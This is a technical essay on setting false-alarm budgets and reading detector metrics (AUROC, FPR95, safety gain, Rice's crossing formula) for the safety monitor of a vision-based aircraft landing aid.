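According to the FAA's alerting guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts increase the crew's workload, reduce its confidence in the system and affect how it reacts to a real alert, which it may ignore. The guidance does not quantify these effects. Some of the most detailed experience with such alerts comes from military systems that keep fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

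The F-16 had six manual warning systems before it received an automatic one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they often annoyed pilots by warning too early, so pilots ignored them or even switched them off, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite all six. Nuisance alerts may have made the warnings less effective, but the warnings also could not save an unconscious pilot, and the unchanged accident rate does not show how much each problem contributed.

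The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolls the aircraft level and pulls up by itself. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) list its main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. The abstract of *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

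The developers defined a nuisance by measuring when pilots would act. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated its timing and their anxiety. The developers expressed the results as *time available*, which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. They counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

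A similar experiment could help with the landing aid. Designers could have pilots in a simulator follow guidance that drifts slowly away from the runway, and record the error at which the pilots reject it. An alarm at a much smaller error would be a nuisance. The result would be difficult to connect to the monitor, because an OOD score of 0.6 does not correspond to any particular distance from the centreline, whereas Auto GCAS directly estimates a physical quantity, time to impact.

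The 1.5-second criterion also does not specify how many nuisances per flight hour pilots will accept. One pilot quoted in the research on Auto GCAS thought that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up when no collision is imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off. This is only one person's prediction, but it suggests a budget very close to zero for a system that takes control of a fighter. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, so it prevents accidents even though its designers gave priority to avoiding nuisances. That count does not measure how many false fly-ups pilots tolerated.

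Brat and Pai, by contrast, suggest that more frequent false warnings may be tolerable when the monitor guards against something more serious. Hobbs and colleagues accommodate both views by considering the consequences of an interruption. False alarms from an elevator door sensor are acceptable because people can take the stairs, but failing to detect a person in the doorway is not.

I think the effect of false alarms on the landing aid's safety depends mainly on whether the crew can disregard the alarm and keep following the guidance. If the monitor withdraws the guidance automatically, the worst a crew tired of false alarms can do is stop using the aid and land without it. If the monitor only displays a message, false alarms can undo its safety benefit. Suppose dangerous errors occur on 10⁻³ of approaches and the detector catches all of them, but the pilots have seen so many false alarms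 that they disregard one alarm in ten. They then follow dangerous guidance on 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of approaches, 1,000 times the allowance for a hazardous condition. The analyst can't just add this factor to the fault tree, because the tree leaves out crew errors. The designers have to either keep false alarms rare enough that the crew continues to believe the alarm, or have the monitor withdraw the guidance automatically.

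### The share of alarms that are true

Pilots learn how far to trust an alarm partly from how often it turns out to be right. That depends on the monitor's error rates and also on how often there is anything to detect. Let *e* be the probability of a dangerous error on an approach, *r* the probability that the monitor catches it, and *f* the probability of a false alarm on an approach without a dangerous error. Then:

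share of alarms that are true = *e* × *r* ÷ (*e* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *e*))

In the example, *e* is 10⁻³. With a nearly perfect monitor, *r* is close to 1. If *f* is also 10⁻³, true and false alarms are about equally common and half of all alarms are true. If *f* is 5 percent, the share is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05), or about 2 percent. (This is 5 percent of approaches, not of frames.)

| False alarms per approach | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms per 1,000 flights |
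|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻² | 2% | 50 |
| 10⁻² | 9% | 10 |
| 10⁻³ | 50% | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 91% | 0.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 0.01 |

At the rates in the top row, a pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would see about 20 false alarms a year and one true alarm every two and a half years. That pilot probably wouldn't treat the next alarm as an emergency. Only reducing false alarms would help much, because recall *r* is already close to 1.

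Improving the network makes flights safer but lowers the share of alarms that are true. If its developers cut dangerous errors from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per approach and the false-alarm rate stays at 10⁻³, that share falls from 50 percent to 9 percent.

An alerting system can still work when only a low share of its alarms are real. The FAA's accepted probability of a fire in a cargo compartment is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. A smoke detector that raised a false alarm on one flight in a million, a rate invented for illustration, would give 25 false alarms for every fire. But at that rate most pilots would never experience a false alarm, so they would not get used to them. A fire is also dangerous enough to justify treating every alarm as real. The landing aid has neither advantage at 5 percent. Pilots would get false alarms regularly, and each would interrupt a landing that was going well.

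### A budget for the landing aid

Suppose the designers adopt the minor limit of 10⁻³ false alarms per approach, and the airline requires a go-around after every alarm. The FAA's accepted rate for go-arounds of all kinds is 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. False alarms would raise the total to 1.7 × 10⁻³, about 2.4 times the accepted rate. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would go from about five go-arounds a week to twelve. If the false-alarm probability were 5 percent per approach, it would have 50 extra go-arounds a day, about 70 times the accepted rate.

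True alarms also force go-arounds. If the network makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors per approach and the monitor catches nearly all of them, true alarms add seven go-arounds a week, for a total of about nineteen. Even a perfect monitor, with no false alarms, would more than double the go-around rate. Changing the threshold cannot remove these interruptions; the developers would have to improve the network or find another source of guidance that lets the crew continue.

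False alarms can also cluster in ways the average rate doesn't show. If a low sun over one runway sets off the detector, it may do so for every airplane with the same aid that lands there in the next half hour. Air traffic controllers would then have to fit a series of go-arounds back into the queue, and the crews would be making their second approaches into the same glare. An analyst who relies only on the severity classes could overlook this, because they describe the effect of an alarm on one airplane.

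The final budget depends on who sets it. A safety analyst who classes the clear-weather false alarm as minor does not need to make a numerical case and would accept one per thousand approaches. An airline might want fewer. If it will accept at most a 10 percent increase in go-arounds from false alarms, the budget is 7 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, about 14 times stricter than the safety limit. The monitor could then react to only about one in 130 of the harmless glare encounters.

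In fog the order reverses, because the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition is stricter than the airline's limit. Auto GCAS offers pilots two settings, one with normal safety margins and one with smaller margins for low flying, and the landing aid might also use different thresholds in different weather. But fog makes both missed errors and false alarms more dangerous, so the designers could not just choose a less sensitive threshold there. They would need a monitor that separates safe from dangerous outputs better in fog than it has to in clear weather.

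## Reading AUROC and FPR95 at a usable threshold

In clear weather, the landing aid's monitor may raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 approaches, and it may miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000. A designer checking whether a published detector could meet these targets will usually find its AUROC and FPR95. The AUROC can't be converted into either error rate, and the FPR95 gives only one of them, at a threshold the aircraft could not use.

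### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC is the detector's average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 percent. Nearly all of those rates are too high for an aircraft. If the monitor alarms on any single flagged frame, the chance of a false alarm on an approach is at least the share of ordinary frames that the detector flags. That share therefore cannot exceed 0.1 percent, so 99.9 percent of the range is unusable. Raising recall from 0 to 100 percent in the usable part would change AUROC by at most 0.001. Requiring several flagged frames before an alarm would permit a higher share, but most of the range would still be unusable.

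Suppose two detectors score the same 10,000 ordinary images and 1,000 OOD images:

- Detector A gives 500 of the ordinary images higher scores than any OOD image, and the other 9,500 lower scores than any OOD image.
- Detector B gives its highest score to one ordinary image. Next come 950 OOD images, then the other 9,999 ordinary images, and at the bottom the last 50 OOD images.

For both detectors, the OOD image scores higher in 95 percent of all pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.950. Their false positive rates are very different:

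| Recall needed | Ordinary images A flags | Ordinary images B flags |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 (5%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| 95% | 500 (5%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Above 95% | 500 (5%) | 10,000 (100%) |

At 95 percent recall, A's false positive rate is 500 times B's. Over an approach of 1,800 ordinary frames, A would flag 90 on average and B would flag 0.18. Above 95 percent recall, A has the lower false positive rate, because B has to flag every ordinary image to detect the last 50 OOD images. A might be a detector that wrongly flags long shadows, which are common in ordinary images, and B might be one that misses dirt on the lens.

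Published results contain less extreme cases. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduced a detector called ODIN and compared it with an older one that uses the network's confidence in its top answer. For one network, the older detector had an AUROC of 84.1 percent on images of random noise, and ODIN had 84.0 percent on shrunken photographs from another dataset. At the threshold where each flagged 5 percent of ordinary images, the older detector caught 1.8 percent of the noise images and ODIN caught 44.1 percent of the photographs. These results don't show which detector is better, because the OOD images were different, but they do show that detection rates at the same false alarm rate can differ widely even when AUROCs are nearly equal.

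### Two meanings of FPR95

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 refers to a single threshold, but a "false positive" can be either a false alarm or a missed detection, depending on which class the researchers call positive.

If OOD images are positive, FPR95 is the share of ordinary images that the detector wrongly flags when it misses 5 percent of OOD images. If ordinary images are positive, it is the share of OOD images that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones. The ten example images from earlier have an FPR95 of 40 percent under the first convention and 20 percent under the second, and an AUROC of 0.92 under both.

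The choice of positive class can change which detector looks better. With OOD images as positive, detector A has an FPR95 of 5 percent and detector B has 0.01 percent. With ordinary images as positive, A has 0 percent and B has 5 percent.

The ODIN paper treats ordinary images as positive. In its headline result, FPR95 fell from 34.7 to 4.3 percent, so far fewer OOD images got past a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary images. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD images as positive. In one of its experiments, training detectors on a large collection of unusual examples cut the average FPR95 from 34.9 to 9.5 percent. Both papers start from the same confidence-based detector and report almost the same FPR95 for it, but the ODIN paper's 34.7 percent is a miss rate, while the 34.9 percent in the Outlier Exposure paper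 is a false alarm rate.

OpenOOD, a benchmark that compares dozens of detectors, has used both conventions. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated ordinary images as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) switched to treating OOD images as positive, which it describes as the convention in machine learning. By these definitions, FPR95 measures missed detections in the first version and false alarms in the second.

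Some papers are inconsistent about what FPR95 measures. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD images as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95 percent of ordinary data is classified correctly. Under that definition, every detector would score exactly 5 percent, so the published figures are presumably miss rates. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines FPR95 as the share of OOD images mistaken for ordinary ones, but then describes it as a tendency to raise false alarms. The ODIN convention is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), so readers can't infer a paper's convention from its date either.

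A reader can usually work out the meaning in this order:

1. Find the sentence that names the positive class, which is often in an appendix.
2. Compare it with the paper's description of a false positive. Accepting an OOD image as ordinary is a miss, and flagging an ordinary image is a false alarm.
3. Find out which images the researchers used to set the threshold. If they set it so that 95 percent of ordinary images pass, FPR95 is a miss rate. If they set it to catch 95 percent of OOD images, FPR95 is a false alarm rate. When the descriptions conflict, this is better evidence than the label.
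4. If the answer is still unclear, check which class the evaluation code treats as positive, or recalculate the figure from the scores. Without either, the figure has no place in a safety assessment.

### From FPR95 to the deployed threshold

Even when read correctly, FPR95 fixes one of the two error rates at 5 percent. Depending on which rate is fixed, that is 500 times the permitted share of dangerous errors missed or 50 times the highest usable share of ordinary frames flagged.

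A simple model shows how much can change between that point and a usable one. Suppose a detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for ordinary frames and one for OOD frames, and its FPR95 is 5 percent. The centres of the curves are then 3.29 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.99, which would be an excellent benchmark result. Moving the threshold gives:

| Threshold set for | OOD frames missed | Ordinary frames flagged |
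|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 flag per 1,000 ordinary frames | 42% | 0.1% |
| 1 miss per 10,000 OOD frames | 0.01% | 67% |

A detector could achieve the last two rates at the same threshold only if the centres were 6.8 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.9999993. Benchmark tables often list AUROC to a tenth of a percentage point, so this detector would appear as 100.0, as would many much worse detectors.

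The landing aid's targets apply to approaches and dangerous errors rather than single frames, and filtering over time may close part of the gap. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially at the extremes, where these thresholds lie, so the designers have to measure the error rates at the threshold they intend to use.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, did this for a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained network. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested the detectors on nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine control, with 20 runs of each kind. Every fault began a third of the way through a run of up to 500 steps. Their FPR95 is a false alarm rate.

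For eight of the nine faults, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95. The exception was a fault that altered the lander's motion only when its main engine fired. For that fault, the detector with the best AUROC (0.636) had an FPR95 of 88 percent, while another had an FPR95 of 76 percent with an AUROC of 0.489, no better than chance. In this one simulation, AUROC was therefore a good guide to which detector would have the lowest FPR95, but not to the FPR95 value itself. The best detectors for two other faults had similar AUROCs, 0.927 and 0.919, but FPR95s of 17 and 51 percent.

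Neither AUROC nor FPR95 predicted how quickly a detector would raise an alarm. The detector with the best average on both metrics, which predicts the lander's next state and scores the prediction error, was the slowest of the eight at its actual threshold. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334, counting runs that never produced an alarm as 334. That threshold was the highest score the detector gave to a separate set of normal data. A designer who can tolerate few false alarms might well choose a threshold the same way.

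For a fault that exaggerated all the lander's movements, this detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and an average delay of 297 steps. A detector that looks for unusual patterns over recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.899, but a delay of 27 steps. At the landing aid's 10 frames per second, those delays would be about 30 seconds and 3 seconds.

Mittag and colleagues also found that the timing of test data can inflate AUROC. One detector's scores tended to rise late in a run even without a fault. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when they compared scores from before and after each fault began, but 0.539 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same time steps. A landing test likewise needs to compare images from the same point in the descent, because the runway fills more of the image as the aircraft descends.

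The test also needs one threshold for all conditions, chosen in advance. When OOD images are the positive class, researchers reset the threshold for each OOD dataset to reach 95 percent recall, so the FPR95s in a table come from different thresholds. Doing that in flight would require already knowing which unfamiliar condition the aircraft was in. Tuning other settings on the test data causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues list the ODIN paper among earlier works that did this, and use separate validation images to avoid overoptimistic results.

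A useful report gives both kinds of error at that threshold, as counts, for each condition. For the landing aid, it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Approaches with a dangerous error | Of these, missed | Approaches with safe output | Of these, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 2 | 2 | 9,998 | 3 |
| Low sun | 100 | 1 | 900 | 120 |
| Dirty lens | 10 | 10 | 190 | 1 |
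| Total | 112 | 13 | 11,088 | 124 |

The monitor misses 1 percent of dangerous errors in low sun and all of those caused by dirt, so its overall miss rate of about 12 percent combines two different engineering problems. The two errors in ordinary daylight are too few to support an estimate.

Separate counts also let the analyst correct for how often each condition occurs in service. Low sun makes up about one in eleven test approaches but only one in a hundred approaches in service. If dirt is rare enough to ignore, the false-alarm rate in service would be about 1.5 × 10⁻³ per approach, which is roughly a seventh of the test rate of 1.1 × 10⁻² but still above the budget.

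### OOD images and wrong outputs

Unlike OOD benchmarks, which count unfamiliar images, the table counts dangerous errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. In the paper, a model's *scope* is the set of inputs it gets right, and monitors should reject *out-of-model-scope* inputs whether or not they resemble the training data.

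One reason is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. When the researchers brightened a set of test photographs by increasing amounts, a network's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. Any cutoff for calling the photographs OOD would be arbitrary, but the network still classified each one either correctly or incorrectly.

Their main argument is that even a perfect OOD detector would make two kinds of mistake. It would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, and accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. They measured both by simulating a perfect detector, which was possible because they knew which dataset each image came from. They tested two types of network and 27 OOD datasets, which contained new categories of object, altered images, or images modified deliberately to fool the network.

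The perfect detector did best with new categories, because the network is always wrong about an object it has no category for. It still typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It did worse with altered and deliberately modified images. A miss rate of 7 percent would be 700 times the landing aid's target. The miss rate depends on the mix of images and would probably be higher in service, where OOD inputs are rarer and errors on ordinary inputs make up a larger share of the total.

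Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the same 54 combinations of network and dataset. The results differed depending on whether they counted the OOD images or the errors each monitor caught. One monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. A designer who chose from an OOD leaderboard could therefore pick the wrong monitor.

Developers who test a monitor against a network's errors have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the network, because retraining changes which images the monitor should reject. This is probably unavoidable in a safety assessment, since the fault tree uses the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when this particular network is wrong.

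The approach has spread, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to choose thresholds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses the term differently, to mean the case described earlier in which the network's usual internal features are absent. The network could still happen to be right on such an input.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

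Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score what happens to the whole system after each output, once for safety and once for progress with its task. From these scores they calculate three measures:

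- **Safety gain** is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how much less safe the monitored system is than one whose model is always right.
- **Availability cost** is how much of its task the system fails to do because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the model would cause without a monitor. In the simplest version, every wrong output is equally harmful. Safety gain is then the share of all images that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. The two error rates follow directly:

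miss rate = residual hazard ÷ (safety gain + residual hazard)

false alarm rate = availability cost ÷ (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

The division matters because the three measures depend on how many errors the test set contains. A residual hazard of 1 percent is good if the model is wrong on half the images, but very poor if it is wrong on only 1 percent.

A monitor that scores well on individual frames can do poorly when the whole system is scored. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor seemed good when judged frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and its availability cost was 0.800 when measured by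 what happened to the car.

The losses rose so sharply because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could eliminate hundreds of frames of driving. A landing aid that withdraws its guidance and does not restore it would behave the same way.

In another of their experiments, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It seemed to remove about 80 percent of the hazard when they counted the unsafe sites it rejected, but only about a third when they compared the sites the drone finally chose (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212). Rejecting a good site could be dangerous because there might not be another. Withdrawing good guidance in fog could harm a landing for a similar reason.

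The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes using simulation to run the same scenarios with and without a monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for self-driving cars.

### Three monitors for runway detection

The runway study by Dario and colleagues applies the measures image by image to a task similar to the landing aid's. Besides the OOD detector described earlier, they tested two other monitors. The first checks the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions the designers intended the system for, by using the aircraft's position and attitude to decide whether the aircraft is inside a defined approach cone. The second, an out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor, compares the network's internal values with those it produced on correct detections during training.

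The training images came from 22 runways and the test images from 79 others. The researchers counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, reported an extra one, or drew a box that did not overlap the true one closely enough (the shared area had to be at least 70 percent of the combined area). This standard gives the 20.2 percent error rate mentioned earlier. The first three columns below are percentages of all images, and the last two follow from the formulas above:

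| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 48% | 39% |

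A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal figures in the last two columns. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance, and only the OMS monitor rejected errors at more than twice the rate at which it rejected correct outputs. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, but their combined loss of availability is also close to the sum of the separate losses. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach cone even if the network's output is correct. An aircraft on a normal approach would rarely trigger it.

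The researchers then altered all the test images in five ways at three levels of severity, and retested the OOD and OMS monitors. Each pair of figures below gives the residual hazard, then the availability cost, as percentages of all images. The safety gain is the "network wrong" figure minus the residual hazard.

| Alteration | Severity | Network wrong | OOD | OMS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
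| Brightness | 1 | 28.1 | 4.3 / 57.2 | 21.5 / 8.5 | 3.3 / 58.9 |
| | 2 | 45.1 | 0.5 / 53.7 | 32.3 / 9.0 | 0.5 / 53.9 |
| | 3 | 60.5 | 0.0 / 39.5 | 40.1 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 39.5 |
| Defocus blur | 1 | 24.6 | 17.3 / 26.7 | 19.2 / 8.2 | 14.1 / 31.7 |
| | 2 | 42.1 | 0.0 / 57.9 | 32.7 / 11.6 | 0.0 / 57.9 |
| | 3 | 61.6 | 0.0 / 38.4 | 48.6 / 15.4 | 0.0 / 38.4 |
| Fog | 1 | 24.2 | 15.3 / 31.1 | 19.2 / 7.6 | 12.6 / 35.1 |
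| | 2 | 26.1 | 6.2 / 58.7 | 20.4 / 8.6 | 5.0 / 60.2 |
| | 3 | 29.3 | 1.2 / 66.6 | 21.3 / 9.0 | 0.9 / 67.2 |
| Frosted blur | 1 | 27.2 | 22.0 / 14.4 | 22.3 / 9.2 | 18.4 / 21.8 |
| | 2 | 38.6 | 32.7 / 13.4 | 32.6 / 10.8 | 27.5 / 21.4 |
| | 3 | 40.7 | 12.4 / 43.3 | 32.4 / 10.4 | 10.1 / 46.0 |
| Random noise | 1 | 31.9 | 0.0 / 67.9 | 28.0 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 67.9 |
| | 2 | 60.0 | 0.0 / 40.0 | 56.3 / 14.6 | 0.0 / 40.0 |
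| | 3 | 81.6 | 0.0 / 18.4 | 76.9 / 8.5 | 0.0 / 18.4 |

The OOD monitor left no residual hazard in six of the fifteen rows, but only by rejecting nearly every image. Its alarms reliably indicated heavy fog but barely distinguished the images that the network got wrong from those it got right. In light fog, the monitor rejected 37 percent of the images the network got wrong and 41 percent of those it got right. In heavy fog, it rejected 96 percent of the wrong ones and 94 percent of the right ones.

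The OOD monitor also missed 85 percent of the network's errors under medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the network's error rate. The OMS monitor missed about as many. Under heavy noise, when the network was wrong on four images in five, the OMS monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors. It did best on unaltered images, so the researchers recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first.

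Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for abnormal images because such images are rare. That may be true of camera noise, but it would not apply to fog if the manufacturer designed the landing aid for fog, because the FAA would then expect the analyst to treat encountering fog as certain. A monitor that rejected 94 percent of correct outputs in heavy fog would make the aid useless in the weather where pilots need it most.

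An analyst also could not put these figures straight into the landing aid's fault tree. A box with too little overlap may not be a dangerous error, because the position calculated from it might still be accurate enough. The test treated each image independently, so it does not show how the rejections would be spread over approaches.

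## Turning a per-frame false alarm rate into alarms per hour

The landing aid is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 approaches, but detector tests such as the runway study score images one at a time. Converting a per-frame rate into a per-approach rate depends on how the flags are spread over an approach's 1,800 frames. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the network's output is safe throughout the approach, so every flag is false, and that one flagged frame is enough to raise an alarm. Requiring several flagged frames before an alarm is a separate design step.

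### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

If the detector flags each of *n* frames with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag on the approach lies between two limits:

*p* ≤ P(at least one flag) ≤ *n* × *p*

The chance of at least one flag during an approach is no smaller than the chance of a flag on the first frame, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit, called the union bound, is the sum of the chances for all the frames. This sum is too high whenever some approaches have several flags, because it counts those approaches more than once. Both limits hold however the frames are related.

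For a budget of 10⁻³ per approach, the union bound limits *p* to 10⁻³ ÷ 1,800, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The limit would be almost exactly the same if the frames were independent. If an approach always had either 1,800 flags or none, the limit would be 10⁻³.

These two values of *p* differ by a factor of 1,800. At the higher value, the bell-curve detector from the previous section misses 42 percent of OOD frames. At the lower value, 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, the threshold rises from 3.1 to 4.9 standard deviations above the ordinary average, and the detector misses 94 percent.

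A designer who knows nothing about the dependence between frames can guarantee meeting the false-alarm budget by using the union bound. A more lenient per-frame limit requires evidence about how flags cluster.

### Counting runs instead of frames

Pilots experience a continuous stretch of flagged frames as one alarm, so the event to count is the start of a run. In this sequence of 20 frames, 1 marks a flagged frame:

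0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0

The detector flagged six frames in three runs, so the flagged fraction is 6/20 = 0.3 and the mean run length is 2 frames. Dividing one by the other gives 0.15 run starts per frame, which is the three starts in 20 frames. In general:

run starts per frame = flagged fraction ÷ mean run length

This is an identity and holds without assuming independence, provided that a run already under way on the first frame counts as starting there.

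At the 5 percent flag rate used earlier, or 90 frames per approach, the alarm rate depends on the run length as follows:

| Mean run length | Run starts per approach | Run starts per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 90 | 45 |
| 30 frames (3 seconds) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 frames (whole approach) | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Whether each start is a new alarm depends on what the monitor does when the flags stop. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, ask whether a machine-learning component that a monitor has switched off may be switched on again. Leaving it off permanently lowers availability, but switching it back on risks rapid alternation between the component and its backup.

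If the landing aid's monitor withdraws the guidance for the rest of the approach, only the first run matters. An analyst should then compare the budget with the share of approaches that have at least one run, which is never higher than the average number of runs per approach. If the monitor instead restores the guidance after, say, 2 seconds without a flag, the analyst should merge runs separated by less than 2 seconds. The three runs in the short sequence would then count as one alarm.

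Analysts need to know the run length at the threshold the aircraft will use, but recordings contain the fewest runs at that threshold. A monitor that exactly meets the budget produces one run per 1,000 approaches. Analysts therefore usually measure the score at lower thresholds and rely on a model for higher ones.

### A smooth score and Rice's formula

Suppose the score on an ordinary approach follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and varies smoothly. Measure it in standard deviations from its average. Let the correlation between two scores *t* seconds apart be

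ρ(*t*) = exp(−*t*² / 2τ²), with τ = 2 seconds

Here τ is the *correlation time*, roughly how long the score takes to stop resembling its earlier values. The correlation between two scores is 0.999 when they are 0.1 seconds apart, 0.61 at 2 seconds, and 0.01 at 6 seconds.

In the 1940s the engineer Stephen Rice derived the average rate at which such a signal rises through a level *u*. The rate depends on how steeply the signal typically moves and how rarely it gets near *u*. For this correlation it is:

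upward crossings per second = exp(−*u*² / 2) ÷ 2πτ

Each upward crossing starts a run. With τ = 2 seconds, a 180-second approach has an average of 14.3 × exp(−*u*²/2) upward crossings. Setting this average to 10⁻³ gives a threshold *u* of about 4.4 standard deviations. A Gaussian score exceeds that threshold with probability 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the permitted *p* is about 11 times what the union bound allows.

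The factor of 11 is the mean run length in frames. Dividing the fraction of time above the threshold by the crossing rate gives a mean run of 1.1 seconds, or 11 frames. The detector flags 1,800 × 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.011 frames per approach on average, and dividing by 11 frames per run gives the budgeted 10⁻³ alarms per approach.

By the same formula, raising the frame rate to 30 frames per second would hardly change the alarm rate, because the detector would flag three times as many frames but each run would also contain three times as many. The union bound doesn't account for runs, so it would become three times stricter for no benefit.

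Rice's formula assumes that the score's statistics stay the same throughout the approach, that its distribution is Gaussian out to the threshold, and that the score is smooth. The last assumption fails if the score jitters from frame to frame. A common model of this jitter is the first-order Gauss–Markov process, whose correlation is exp(−*t*/τ). This process has no definite slope, so the formula gives an infinite crossing rate in continuous time.

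Sampling at 10 frames per second makes the rate finite. With the same τ of 2 seconds and *p* of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, the mean run shortens from 11 frames in the smooth case to about 2, and the expected number of run starts rises to 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach. Some of those starts would fall close together on the same approach, so a monitor that withdraws guidance once would produce fewer alarms than run starts, though still several times the budget.

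A correlation time alone is therefore not enough to set the threshold. One check is to estimate the score's typical slope from pairs of frames one, two and five frames apart. If the estimate keeps growing as the interval shrinks, the score is jittery and the formula will underestimate the alarm rate.

### An effective number of samples

A more common shortcut replaces the 1,800 correlated frames with a smaller number of independent ones, *N*, and sets *p* to the budget divided by *N*. The shortcut is exact if *N* is the chance of at least one flag divided by *p*. In the smooth example, *N* is 10⁻³ ÷ (6.1 × 10⁻⁶), or about 165. However, analysts usually get *N* some other way.

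Counting one sample per correlation time underestimates the alarm rate here. An approach has 90 intervals of 2 seconds, so the permitted *p* becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At the corresponding threshold, Rice's formula gives 1.8 × 10⁻³ alarms per approach, 1.8 times the budget.

A statistical formula given in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a study of false alerts from surveillance systems, does worse here. It estimates the effective number of observations by dividing the actual number by one plus twice the sum of their correlations at every lag, with a small correction for the ends of the record. For noise whose correlation decays exponentially, this is about *k*/2τ, where *k* is the number of observations and τ is measured in sampling intervals. For the smooth score, the formula gives 36 effective frames per approach and more than four times the permitted number of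 alarms.

The formula is correct for the variance of a sum or an average. A second frame half a second after the first adds little to an estimate of the average score, because both scores are high or both are low. It adds more to the chance of crossing a high threshold, because a score just below the threshold on one frame can be just above it five frames later.

| Assumption for the smooth score | Effective samples per approach | Permitted *p* | Expected alarms per approach |
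|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 1,800 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rice's formula | 165 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| One sample per 2 seconds | 90 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Variance formula | 36 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ |
| All frames coincide | 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.12 |

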